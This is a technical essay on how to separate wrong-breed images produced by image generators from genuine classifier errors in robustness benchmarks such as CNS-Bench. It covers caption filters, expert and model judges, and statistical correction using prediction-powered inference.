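The CLIP filter's accuracy gives a rough idea of how many of the lost images were "not class". The filter was right on 90% of out-of-class images, 64% of valid ones and 65% of all images tested, so out-of-class images must have made up about 4% of the total, or at most about 8% allowing for rounding. If the test covered all of the nearly 18,000 labelled images, 4% would be about 700 images, and more than half of the 1,621 images that were no longer clearly in class would have been only "partly class".

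#### What remains after filtering

The formula for the drift share after selection, used above for ImageNet-D, also works for a filter if m and v are the fractions of out-of-class and valid images that the filter keeps. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images are out-of-class. The four-part filter keeps 24 of them and 704 of the 800 valid images, so about 3.3% of the remaining images are out-of-class. The CLIP filter keeps 20 out-of-class and 512 valid images, which gives 3.8%. The two filters are almost equally good by this measure, but the important difference is that the CLIP filter discards 288 valid images, while the four-part filter discards 96.

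The 88% is an average over all kinds of out-of-class images, and the rate is probably higher for a shapeless saxophone than for a dog of the wrong breed. If the filter caught 30% of wrong breeds, 140 of the 200 would remain, and the drift share would fall only from 20% to about 17%.

Comparing an image with its starting image could in principle help detect changes of breed, because the comparison doesn't rely on a class name. But heavy snow also changes the embedding, so a threshold loose enough to accept a snow-covered retriever may also accept a dog with different ears.

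### Two opposite errors

Out-of-class images make the measured drop too large if they aren't filtered out, but a filter that discards difficult but valid images can make the drop too small, because classifiers are most likely to get those images wrong.

An invented example shows both errors. A classifier gets 95% of its baseline images right. Of 1,000 snow images, 600 are valid and easy, 200 valid and hard, and 200 out-of-class. The classifier gets 95% of the easy images right, 45% of the hard ones and none of the out-of-class ones. Each filter has the error rates that Dünkel and colleagues measured. Suppose the CLIP filter discards 160 of the hard images and 128 of the easy ones, while the four-part filter discards 48 of each.

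| Images used | Easy | Hard | Out-of-class | Accuracy | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid images | 600 | 200 | 0 | 82.5% | 12.5 |
| No filter | 600 | 200 | 200 | 66.0% | 29.0 |
| CLIP caption filter | 472 | 40 | 20 | 87.7% | 7.3 |
| Four-part filter | 552 | 152 | 24 | 81.4% | 13.6 |

The true context effect is 12.5 points. An unfiltered test gives an estimate more than twice as large, while the CLIP filter removes so many hard images that the estimate is over 40% too low. The four-part filter's estimate is close to the true effect, partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

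The real results follow the same pattern. Dünkel and colleagues compared ResNet-50's accuracy on images that people had judged valid with its accuracy on filtered and unfiltered sets. Accuracy was lower on the unfiltered images. With the CLIP filter, the drop in accuracy was too small, while the four-part filter gave a curve close to the one based on human labels.

*Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a caption filter has this effect. They split the real photographs of each class into typical and less typical ones. Classifiers did better on the typical photographs, and generated images looked more like the typical photographs too. They argue that selecting images by how well they match their label largely neglects variety. Their study is about training images, but the same preference in a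 test set would remove the unusual images that make the test hard.

#### All six images or none

CNS-Bench keeps a series only if its images at all six strengths pass the filter. The same objects therefore appear at every strength, so a changing mix of classes can't cause the score to fall. The rule also removes more drift, because if an animal has changed at both strengths 2 and 2.5, the whole series is dropped when either image fails the filter.

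However, the filter discards many valid images. If it wrongly rejected 12% of valid images independently at each of the five strengths above 0, it would reject 47% of fully valid series (1 − 0.88⁵). Images in a series resemble each other, so the real loss should be smaller. The researchers kept 192,168 of the 420,000 images, or 46%.

A dog that becomes hard to recognise at strength 2.5 may therefore be missing from the results at strength 1, where it was clear. The share of images kept may also vary widely between changes, since CNS-Bench states only that each has at least 5,000 images out of the 30,000 generated. A smaller drop in fog than in a sandstorm could be partly due to which images were kept.

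The filter may also favour certain classifiers. Dünkel and colleagues avoided filters trained on ImageNet because they wanted to test ImageNet classifiers fairly, but they also tested models based on CLIP and DINOv2. Their filter keeps images whose CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings have changed little, and these models are probably more likely to get such images right. These are the drops between strength 0 and strength 2.5, averaged over all 14 changes:

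| Model | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 5 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 13 |
| ResNet-50 | 18 |

CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on much larger image collections than ImageNet, so they may be more robust. Scoring all the models on the human-labelled images, before any filter removed the hard ones, would help separate the two explanations. The CNS-Bench paper acknowledges that its choice of filtering models could introduce bias.

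### Three images in 300

As a final check, reviewers looked at 300 random images from the finished benchmark, with two people judging each one. They found three out-of-class images, or 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Drift tends to occur at high strengths, and only about 50 of the 300 images would have had a strength of 2.5. If all three out-of-class images were among them, 6% of the images at that strength would have drifted. That would explain only part of ResNet-50's fall in accuracy from 91% to 72%. Even if the classifier never output the requested class on the drifted images, its accuracy on the rest would be about 77%, which is still a drop of 14 points. This is fairly strong evidence that the drop is mostly real for the benchmark as a whole.

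The check of 300 images is very weak evidence about dog breeds in snow. The benchmark has 1,400 combinations of class and change, so a random sample of that size would contain about 0.2 images of golden retrievers in snow on average. All 15 dog breeds in snow would contribute about three images, including some with little or no visible snow. If a fifth of the benchmark's images of dogs in snow showed the wrong breed, the sample would most likely contain one such image or none, and the checkers, who came from various professions, might miss it if it appeared.

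Undetected changes of breed would also distort one of the benchmark's main measures, the failure point, which Dünkel and colleagues define as the lowest strength at which a classifier gets an image wrong. Suppose a golden retriever turns into another breed at strength 1.5. A classifier that can tell the two breeds apart fails at 1.5, while one that can't might keep answering "golden retriever" up to 2.5 and look more robust.

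The researchers acknowledge that some of these problems may remain, writing that "failures cannot always be solely attributed to the targeted nuisance concept" (the intended change, such as snow). They blame biases in the data used to train CLIP, and hope that better generators will reduce them.

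## How to tell a changed breed from a classifier's mistake

The tests described so far differ in how well their checks would reveal a change of breed:

| Test | What it held fixed | What checked the class | Would the check reveal a breed swap? | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptAttack | The class name in the prompt | Other classifiers | Only if one of them separates the breeds well | One classifier labelled 25% of some minivans as snowplows, another 1% |
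| ImageNet* | A learned word for the class | CLIP and crowd workers | Probably not | Missing food caused most of the errors on plates |
| Spawrious | The breed name in the prompt | A captioning model that had to mention "dog" | No | Ordinary training scored 53–84% on new backgrounds |
| LANCE | The rest of the caption | A text check and 15 raters | Probably not | Raters found 95% of the labels plausible |
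| ObjectCompose, ImageNet-E | The object's pixels | The outline of the object | The method mostly prevents one | A new background alone lowered accuracy |
| ImageNet-D | The class name in the prompt | Students and crowd workers | It has no dog breeds | All 25 models did far worse than on photographs |
| RiskyDiff | The class name and typical picture embeddings | A CLIP term during generation | Probably not | Classifiers failed often, but nobody counted wrong classes |
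| CNS-Bench | The starting noise and early layout | Classifiers and CLIP, then two annotators | Sometimes | 29% of images were no longer clearly in class at full strength |

If testers keep the animal's original pixels, they can mostly rely on the original label. Otherwise, a person or a model needs to judge which breed the picture shows.

### Some labels are ambiguous from the start

ImageNet has the classes "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog, husky", so a photograph of a Siberian husky fits both names. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), ImageNet sometimes puts essentially identical groups of images in different classes.

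Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Their seven annotators included dog enthusiasts but no experts in fine-grained classes, so some errors among similar animals probably remain.

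Experts have audited the wild animals more closely. Luccioni and Rolnick, who left out dog breeds, put the error rate at 12.3% overall, ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. Some of the errors come from ambiguous names. The kit fox is a particular species, but a "kit" is also a fox cub, and 92% of the photographs labelled "kit fox" show the young of other foxes. If the training photographs have the same fault, a classifier could get even a perfectly generated kit fox wrong because it learned the name from other species.

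### What people can judge

Luccioni and Rolnick's 20 annotators all had at least graduate-level expertise in their group of animals. They worked independently, and their agreement averaged 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Bird experts tried to name the exact species in every bird photograph and succeeded for 86.8%. The rest either didn't show the features that distinguish the species or showed birds that nobody can identify from a picture alone. The expert who relabelled the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues found 30% of the "mink" photographs ambiguous, for example because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden.

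Careful people without this expertise make many more mistakes. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled 625 classes, including the dog breeds. They later rechecked photographs where they had rejected the original ImageNet label and GPT-4o had disagreed with their replacement. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. They saw the competing answers without knowing their sources, which reduces bias, but a plausible suggestion can still sway people.

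Volkov and colleagues cite earlier research in which one expert label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for fine-grained classes. A tester with a limited budget should therefore pay one breeder to label 400 dog images before paying ten crowd workers to label each image. The breeder shouldn't know which breed the prompt requested.

### What vision-language models can judge

Recent vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can be much less accurate when the options are closely related. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL correctly answered 96.28% of multiple-choice questions about 120 dog breeds, but the wrong options were other breeds, and most breeds look nothing like a husky. InternVL3 scored 90.75% at telling one bird genus from another, but only 61.18% when the options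 were species from the same genus. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did worse as the classes became finer.

In Kisel and colleagues' 2026 experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the options it was given. On the same 625 photographs, it scored 99.6% when the three wrong options were random, 90.7% when they were classes that another model often confuses with the right one, and about 75% when it had to choose from all 1,000 classes. Correcting the labels raised the last figure to about 81%. Newer models may do much better, but a tester should still measure a judge's accuracy on the relevant breeds, with malamutes and Eskimo dogs among the options.

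When drift is rare, many of a judge's flags can be false alarms even if it is 96% accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show the wrong breed. A judge with that accuracy might flag 48 of the 50, but also 38 of the 950 correct images, so 44% of its flags would be false alarms.

A classifier that is accurate on photographs may also be less accurate on generated pictures. Yu, Xie and colleagues tested UniWorld-V1, a model that both recognises and generates pictures. A simple classifier built on its features correctly identified 86.0% of real birds, but only 64.9% of birds that UniWorld-V1 had generated from species' names. The model may have generated the wrong birds, or the classifier may work less well on generated ones. The researchers also found that misleading wording could override the visual evidence, so "Which breed is this?" is a safer question than "Is this a golden retriever?"

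### Why CLIP is a doubtful judge

Many testers use CLIP to filter their images, but it is less accurate on real photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of such photographs, CounterAnimal. One version of CLIP recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% of those on grass. Across all 45 animal classes, every version of CLIP tested did worse on the unusual backgrounds, by 9 to 30 percentage points. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were less affected.

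A CLIP filter may therefore discard the images a context test needs. If it kept polar bears at the rates above, it would keep 98 of 100 on snow and 71 of 100 on grass, and the 27 additional images lost on grass would probably include many that are also hard for other classifiers. A real filter compares a score with a threshold instead of choosing among classes, so its losses could be smaller or larger. In CNS-Bench, the caption filter discarded 36% of the valid images.

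Researchers disagree about how much of CLIP's drop comes from the background. Wang and colleagues picked the backgrounds on which one version of CLIP had done best and worst, which exaggerates the gap for that version in particular. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed the backgrounds. The gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points with one model but only from 17.0 to 15.2 with another, so the animals in the two groups must differ in other ways too.

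*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) traces which part of each picture CLIP relied on, and attributes only about 7% of its errors on CounterAnimal to the background and about 60% to confusion between similar classes. The method may undercount the background's influence, because CLIP can rely mainly on the animal while a snowy background still changes its choice between two similar species. But even if the figures are right, CLIP is poorly suited to checking breeds, because its most common error is confusing similar animals, which is the error that such a check most needs to avoid.

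The wording of the caption also affects whether a classifier recognises a breed. Kisel and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, recognised none of the "bluetick" photographs under that name but 78% of them under "Bluetick Coonhound". Filtering with bare class names could therefore discard every image of a breed.

### Why an ImageNet classifier is a circular judge

A second ImageNet classifier covers all 120 breeds, but as a judge it may make the same mistakes as the classifier under test, because both were trained on the same photographs. If both have learned to associate snow with huskies, both will output "husky" for a correctly drawn retriever in snow. The tester will then discard the picture as label drift, and the test will miss an error it was meant to find.

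The two can also share ImageNet's labelling mistakes. Volkov and colleagues compared models on photographs with a single correct label:

| Model | All such photographs | Original label was right | Original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet | 91.5% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 80.9% | 46.1% |

Both models do worse on the mislabelled photographs, but their order reverses. This is consistent with EVA-02 having partly learned ImageNet's mistakes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* also notes that more accurate models use biases in the labels to choose the "correct" one of two equivalent classes.

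A specialised dog classifier doesn't automatically solve this problem. Yu, Xie and colleagues quote 97.3% accuracy for the best one on Stanford Dogs, but that dataset takes its photographs from ImageNet. It would be better to use a model trained on photographs whose breeds owners or breeders had confirmed, and to show it only the animal.

### Four tests

With a reasonable judge available, a tester can run four tests on a set of snow images. None is conclusive alone.

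#### Score "dog" as well as the breed

The tester scores each answer twice, once against the requested breed and once against the label "dog", which accepts any of the 120 breeds. If breed accuracy falls by 16 points in snow but dog accuracy falls by only 1, almost all the extra errors are confusions between breeds. If dog accuracy falls by 12 points instead, the tester should first look for pictures with no visible dog.

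This test separates missing or unrecognisable dogs from breed errors, but it can't show what caused the breed errors. A husky drawn in place of a retriever and a retriever mistaken for a husky both count as "dog". Agarwal and colleagues found many confusions between similar animals in real photographs, where no generator could have changed the species.

#### See where the errors go

Next, the tester counts how often the classifier outputs each breed by mistake. If huskies, malamutes and Samoyeds make up 10% of the errors on baseline images and 65% in snow, the snow has clearly had some effect. But it may have changed either the dogs in the images or the classifier's answers, and this count can't distinguish the two because both would increase the share of sled dogs.

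A pattern like this does little to distinguish label drift from a classifier's mistake. Suppose the tester would expect it with probability 0.7 if the generator had changed the breeds and 0.6 if the classifier were relying on the snow. By Bayes' rule, seeing the pattern multiplies the odds of label drift by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. If the tester initially considered the two explanations equally likely, the probability of drift rises from 50% to about 54%.

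The test is more useful when its result fits neither explanation well. If most of the new wrong labels are spaniels and terriers, for example, the tester should look for other faults, such as badly drawn faces.

#### Remove the background

The tester can cut out the dog, place it on plain grey, and show it to both the judge and the classifier. For a picture requested as a golden retriever that the classifier labelled "husky" in the snow, the results suggest different causes:

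| Judge's answer on grey | Classifier's answer on grey | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | Golden retriever | The snowy background misled the classifier |
| Golden retriever | Husky | Something about this dog misled the classifier, such as snow on its coat |
| Husky | Husky | The generator drew a husky |
| Husky | Golden retriever | The generator probably drew a husky, but the cut-out may be poor |

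Rubinstein and colleagues cut out the objects from the ImageNet-D images with new backgrounds and put them on grey. The share that CLIP recognised rose from 17.6% to 60.4%, so most of the pictures evidently did contain a recognisable object of the requested class. Part of the rise would have happened anyway, because the images were chosen because CLIP had misclassified them, and almost any change to such images will turn some failures into successes.

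When the program chose the cut-out that looked most like the requested class, accuracy rose further, to 68.0%. A tester looking for drift should avoid this method, because if a picture contains several dogs or a poorly outlined one, the program will pick whichever cut-out looks most like a retriever, which makes a wrong label look correct.

Cropping can itself cause errors. EVA-02's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell by 10.8 points when Volkov and colleagues showed it only the largest object in each. The tester therefore has to cut out the baseline dogs the same way and compare the two sets of cut-outs.

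A gap that remains after removing the backgrounds doesn't prove that the generator changed any breeds. On CounterAnimal, at least 8.5 points of the gap remained without the backgrounds, although every animal was real. The evidence for a changed breed is stronger when the two sets should contain the same animal, as with LANCE, where masking the background didn't reduce the drop. This comparison isn't possible for a dog generated from scratch, because it has no original.

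#### Compare with real photographs

If the classifier also fails on real golden retrievers in snow, the generator can't be the only cause. Suppose its accuracy drops by 5 points on real photographs and 16 on generated ones. The other 11 points could come from label drift, within-class shift or oddities common to generated pictures. Testing on real photographs gives an independent estimate of the context effect, but it can't show whether a particular generated dog is a retriever.

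Somebody needs to confirm the breed in each photograph, since an image search for "golden retriever snow" may introduce wrong labels. The tester also has to choose the photographs before running the classifier, to avoid the kind of selection that Wang and colleagues used. Measuring a small drop in accuracy takes many photographs. With 400 in snow and 400 elsewhere, and accuracies of 85% and 90%, the margin of error on the 5-point drop is about 4.6 points. Photographing the same dogs in both places would usually narrow that margin and also keep the animals constant.

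Real photographs would help most for classes with unusually large drops in accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but some classes barely changed and others lost more than 50 points. CLIP may recognise the classes with the largest losses by their surroundings, or the editor may tend to distort them. A few hundred photographs of these classes would help to tell the two explanations apart.

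### Correcting the score with an expert's sample

An expert can't look at 10,000 dogs, but a model can. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. The model judges every image, the expert checks a random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the model's overall result. In the notation of *PERRY* (2025), which describes the method, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(X_i))

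Here f(X) is the model's prediction for an image, Y is the expert's judgement, N is the number of images that have only a model prediction, and n is the size of the expert's sample. The first term is the average of the model's predictions. The second is the average amount by which the model's predictions were too low or too high on the sample.

According to *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the 95% margin of error is

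1.96 × √(σ²_{f−Y} / n + σ²_f / N)

where σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_f is the variance of its judgements. With a large N, the second term is tiny, so the margin depends mostly on how often the model and the expert disagree.

#### A worked example

Suppose a tester has generated 10,000 pictures of golden retrievers in snow. The classifier outputs "golden retriever" for 73.75% of them, compared with 90% of the baseline images, so the measured drop is 16.25 points. A model judges all 10,000, and a breeder looks at a separate random sample of 400, which the model judges too. With invented numbers, the sample looks like this:

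| Breeder's answer | Classifier's answer | Images | Of these, model judges "golden retriever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | Golden retriever | 289 | 279 |
| Golden retriever | Another breed | 51 | 39 |
| Another breed | Golden retriever | 6 | 4 |
| Another breed | Another breed | 54 | 6 |
| All | | 400 | 328 |

The model rejects 12 of the 51 retrievers that the classifier got wrong, but only 10 of the 289 that it got right. A model that is also less accurate on retrievers in snow would be expected to show this bias.

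The model labels 82.4% of all 10,000 images as golden retrievers. In the sample of 400, it labels 328 as golden retrievers and the breeder labels 340, so the correction is 12/400, or 3 points. The corrected share is therefore 85.4%, and the drift share is 14.6%. The margin of error is 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 points for the breeder's sample alone.

To find the classifier's accuracy on the real retrievers, the tester applies the same correction to the share of images that show a retriever *and* that the classifier got right. Say the model puts this share at 71.2%. On the sample, it counted 283 such images and the breeder counted 289, which adds 1.5 points and gives 72.7%. The accuracy is then

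a = 72.7 / 85.4 = 85.1%

The usual approximation for the error of a ratio gives a margin of about 2.2 points. The breeder's sample alone would have given 85.0% (289/340), with a margin of 3.8 points.

The context effect is therefore 90 − 85.1 = 4.9 points. If the baseline comes from another 10,000 images, all showing the right breed, the margin of error is about 2.3 points. Snow makes this classifier less accurate, but label drift accounts for most of the measured 16.25-point drop.

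#### When the correction works

A poor model can make the basic estimate less precise than the expert's sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's judgements a weight λ, chosen from the data. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the expert's sample, and with λ = 1 it is the formula above. The tuned estimate is essentially never less precise than either.

The breeder's sample has to be random. If the breeder looks only at pictures that the classifier got wrong, the sample misses wrong breeds that the classifier labeled "golden retriever", and the simple average in the formula no longer applies. The correction also moves the estimate toward the breeder's judgment, which may be wrong. Having a second breeder label 100 of the same pictures would show how far that judgment can be trusted.

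### One dog in the snow

The tests can also help with a single picture, such as the one in the opening example, where the prompt asked for a golden retriever and the classifier labelled the husky-like dog "Siberian husky". All the results below are invented.

The classifier gives 99% of its probability to dog breeds, so it has detected a dog. Nearly all of that goes to the Siberian husky, the malamute and the Eskimo dog, which we would expect whether the breed changed or the classifier made a mistake. When the tester puts the dog on a grey background, the classifier still outputs "Siberian husky". When the tester pastes a real golden retriever into the same snowy scene, the classifier correctly outputs "golden retriever", so this scene doesn't make it label every dog a husky.

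Three breeders look at the grey version without knowing the requested class, and all of them identify it as a Siberian husky. The tester therefore judges the picture out-of-class and the classifier correct, removes the picture from the accuracy calculation, and counts it towards the drift share. If the breeders had seen a golden retriever, the picture would have stayed in the test and the classifier's answer would have counted as a real error.

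Now suppose the dog has a cream coat, half-raised ears and a broad muzzle. One breeder says it's a golden retriever, another thinks it's a retriever-husky cross, and a third won't name a breed. With a real animal, someone might be able to find out. Volkov and colleagues had a photograph of either a Saharan horned viper or a sidewinder, which look nearly identical to non-experts. They settled which it was by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A generated dog has no parents, owner or birthplace, so the picture is all there is to go on. ImageNet also has no class for crossbreeds, so no label is right.

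If the prompt asks for a Siberian husky and the breeders agree that the dog could equally be an Eskimo dog, the tester can also accept both labels. Vasudevan and colleagues did this for real photographs when an object could plausibly belong to either of two classes.

Researchers have scored pictures without a valid label in different ways. Kisel and colleagues counted every answer to such a picture as correct in their 2026 experiments, while Volkov and colleagues left the pictures out. Suppose 1,000 snow images show 800 clear golden retrievers, 120 dogs of other breeds and 80 dogs that nobody can classify, and the classifier gets 680 of the golden retrievers right. Leaving out the last two groups gives an accuracy of 85%. Counting the 80 unclassifiable dogs as correct raises it to 86.4%, and counting them as errors lowers it to 77.3%. Leaving out the unclassifiable dogs is the fairest choice,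 because no answer could have been right, but the tester should also report that they made up 8% of the images.
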